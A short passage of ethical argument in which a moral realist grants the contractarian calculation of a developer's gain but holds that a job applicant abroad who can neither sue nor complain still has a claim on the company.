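A realist can also accept the contractarian calculation of what the developer will gain but deny that it settles what the developer should do. If, by that calculation, the developer does better to ignore a job applicant abroad who can neither sue nor complain, the realist can say that the applicant still has a claim on the company.
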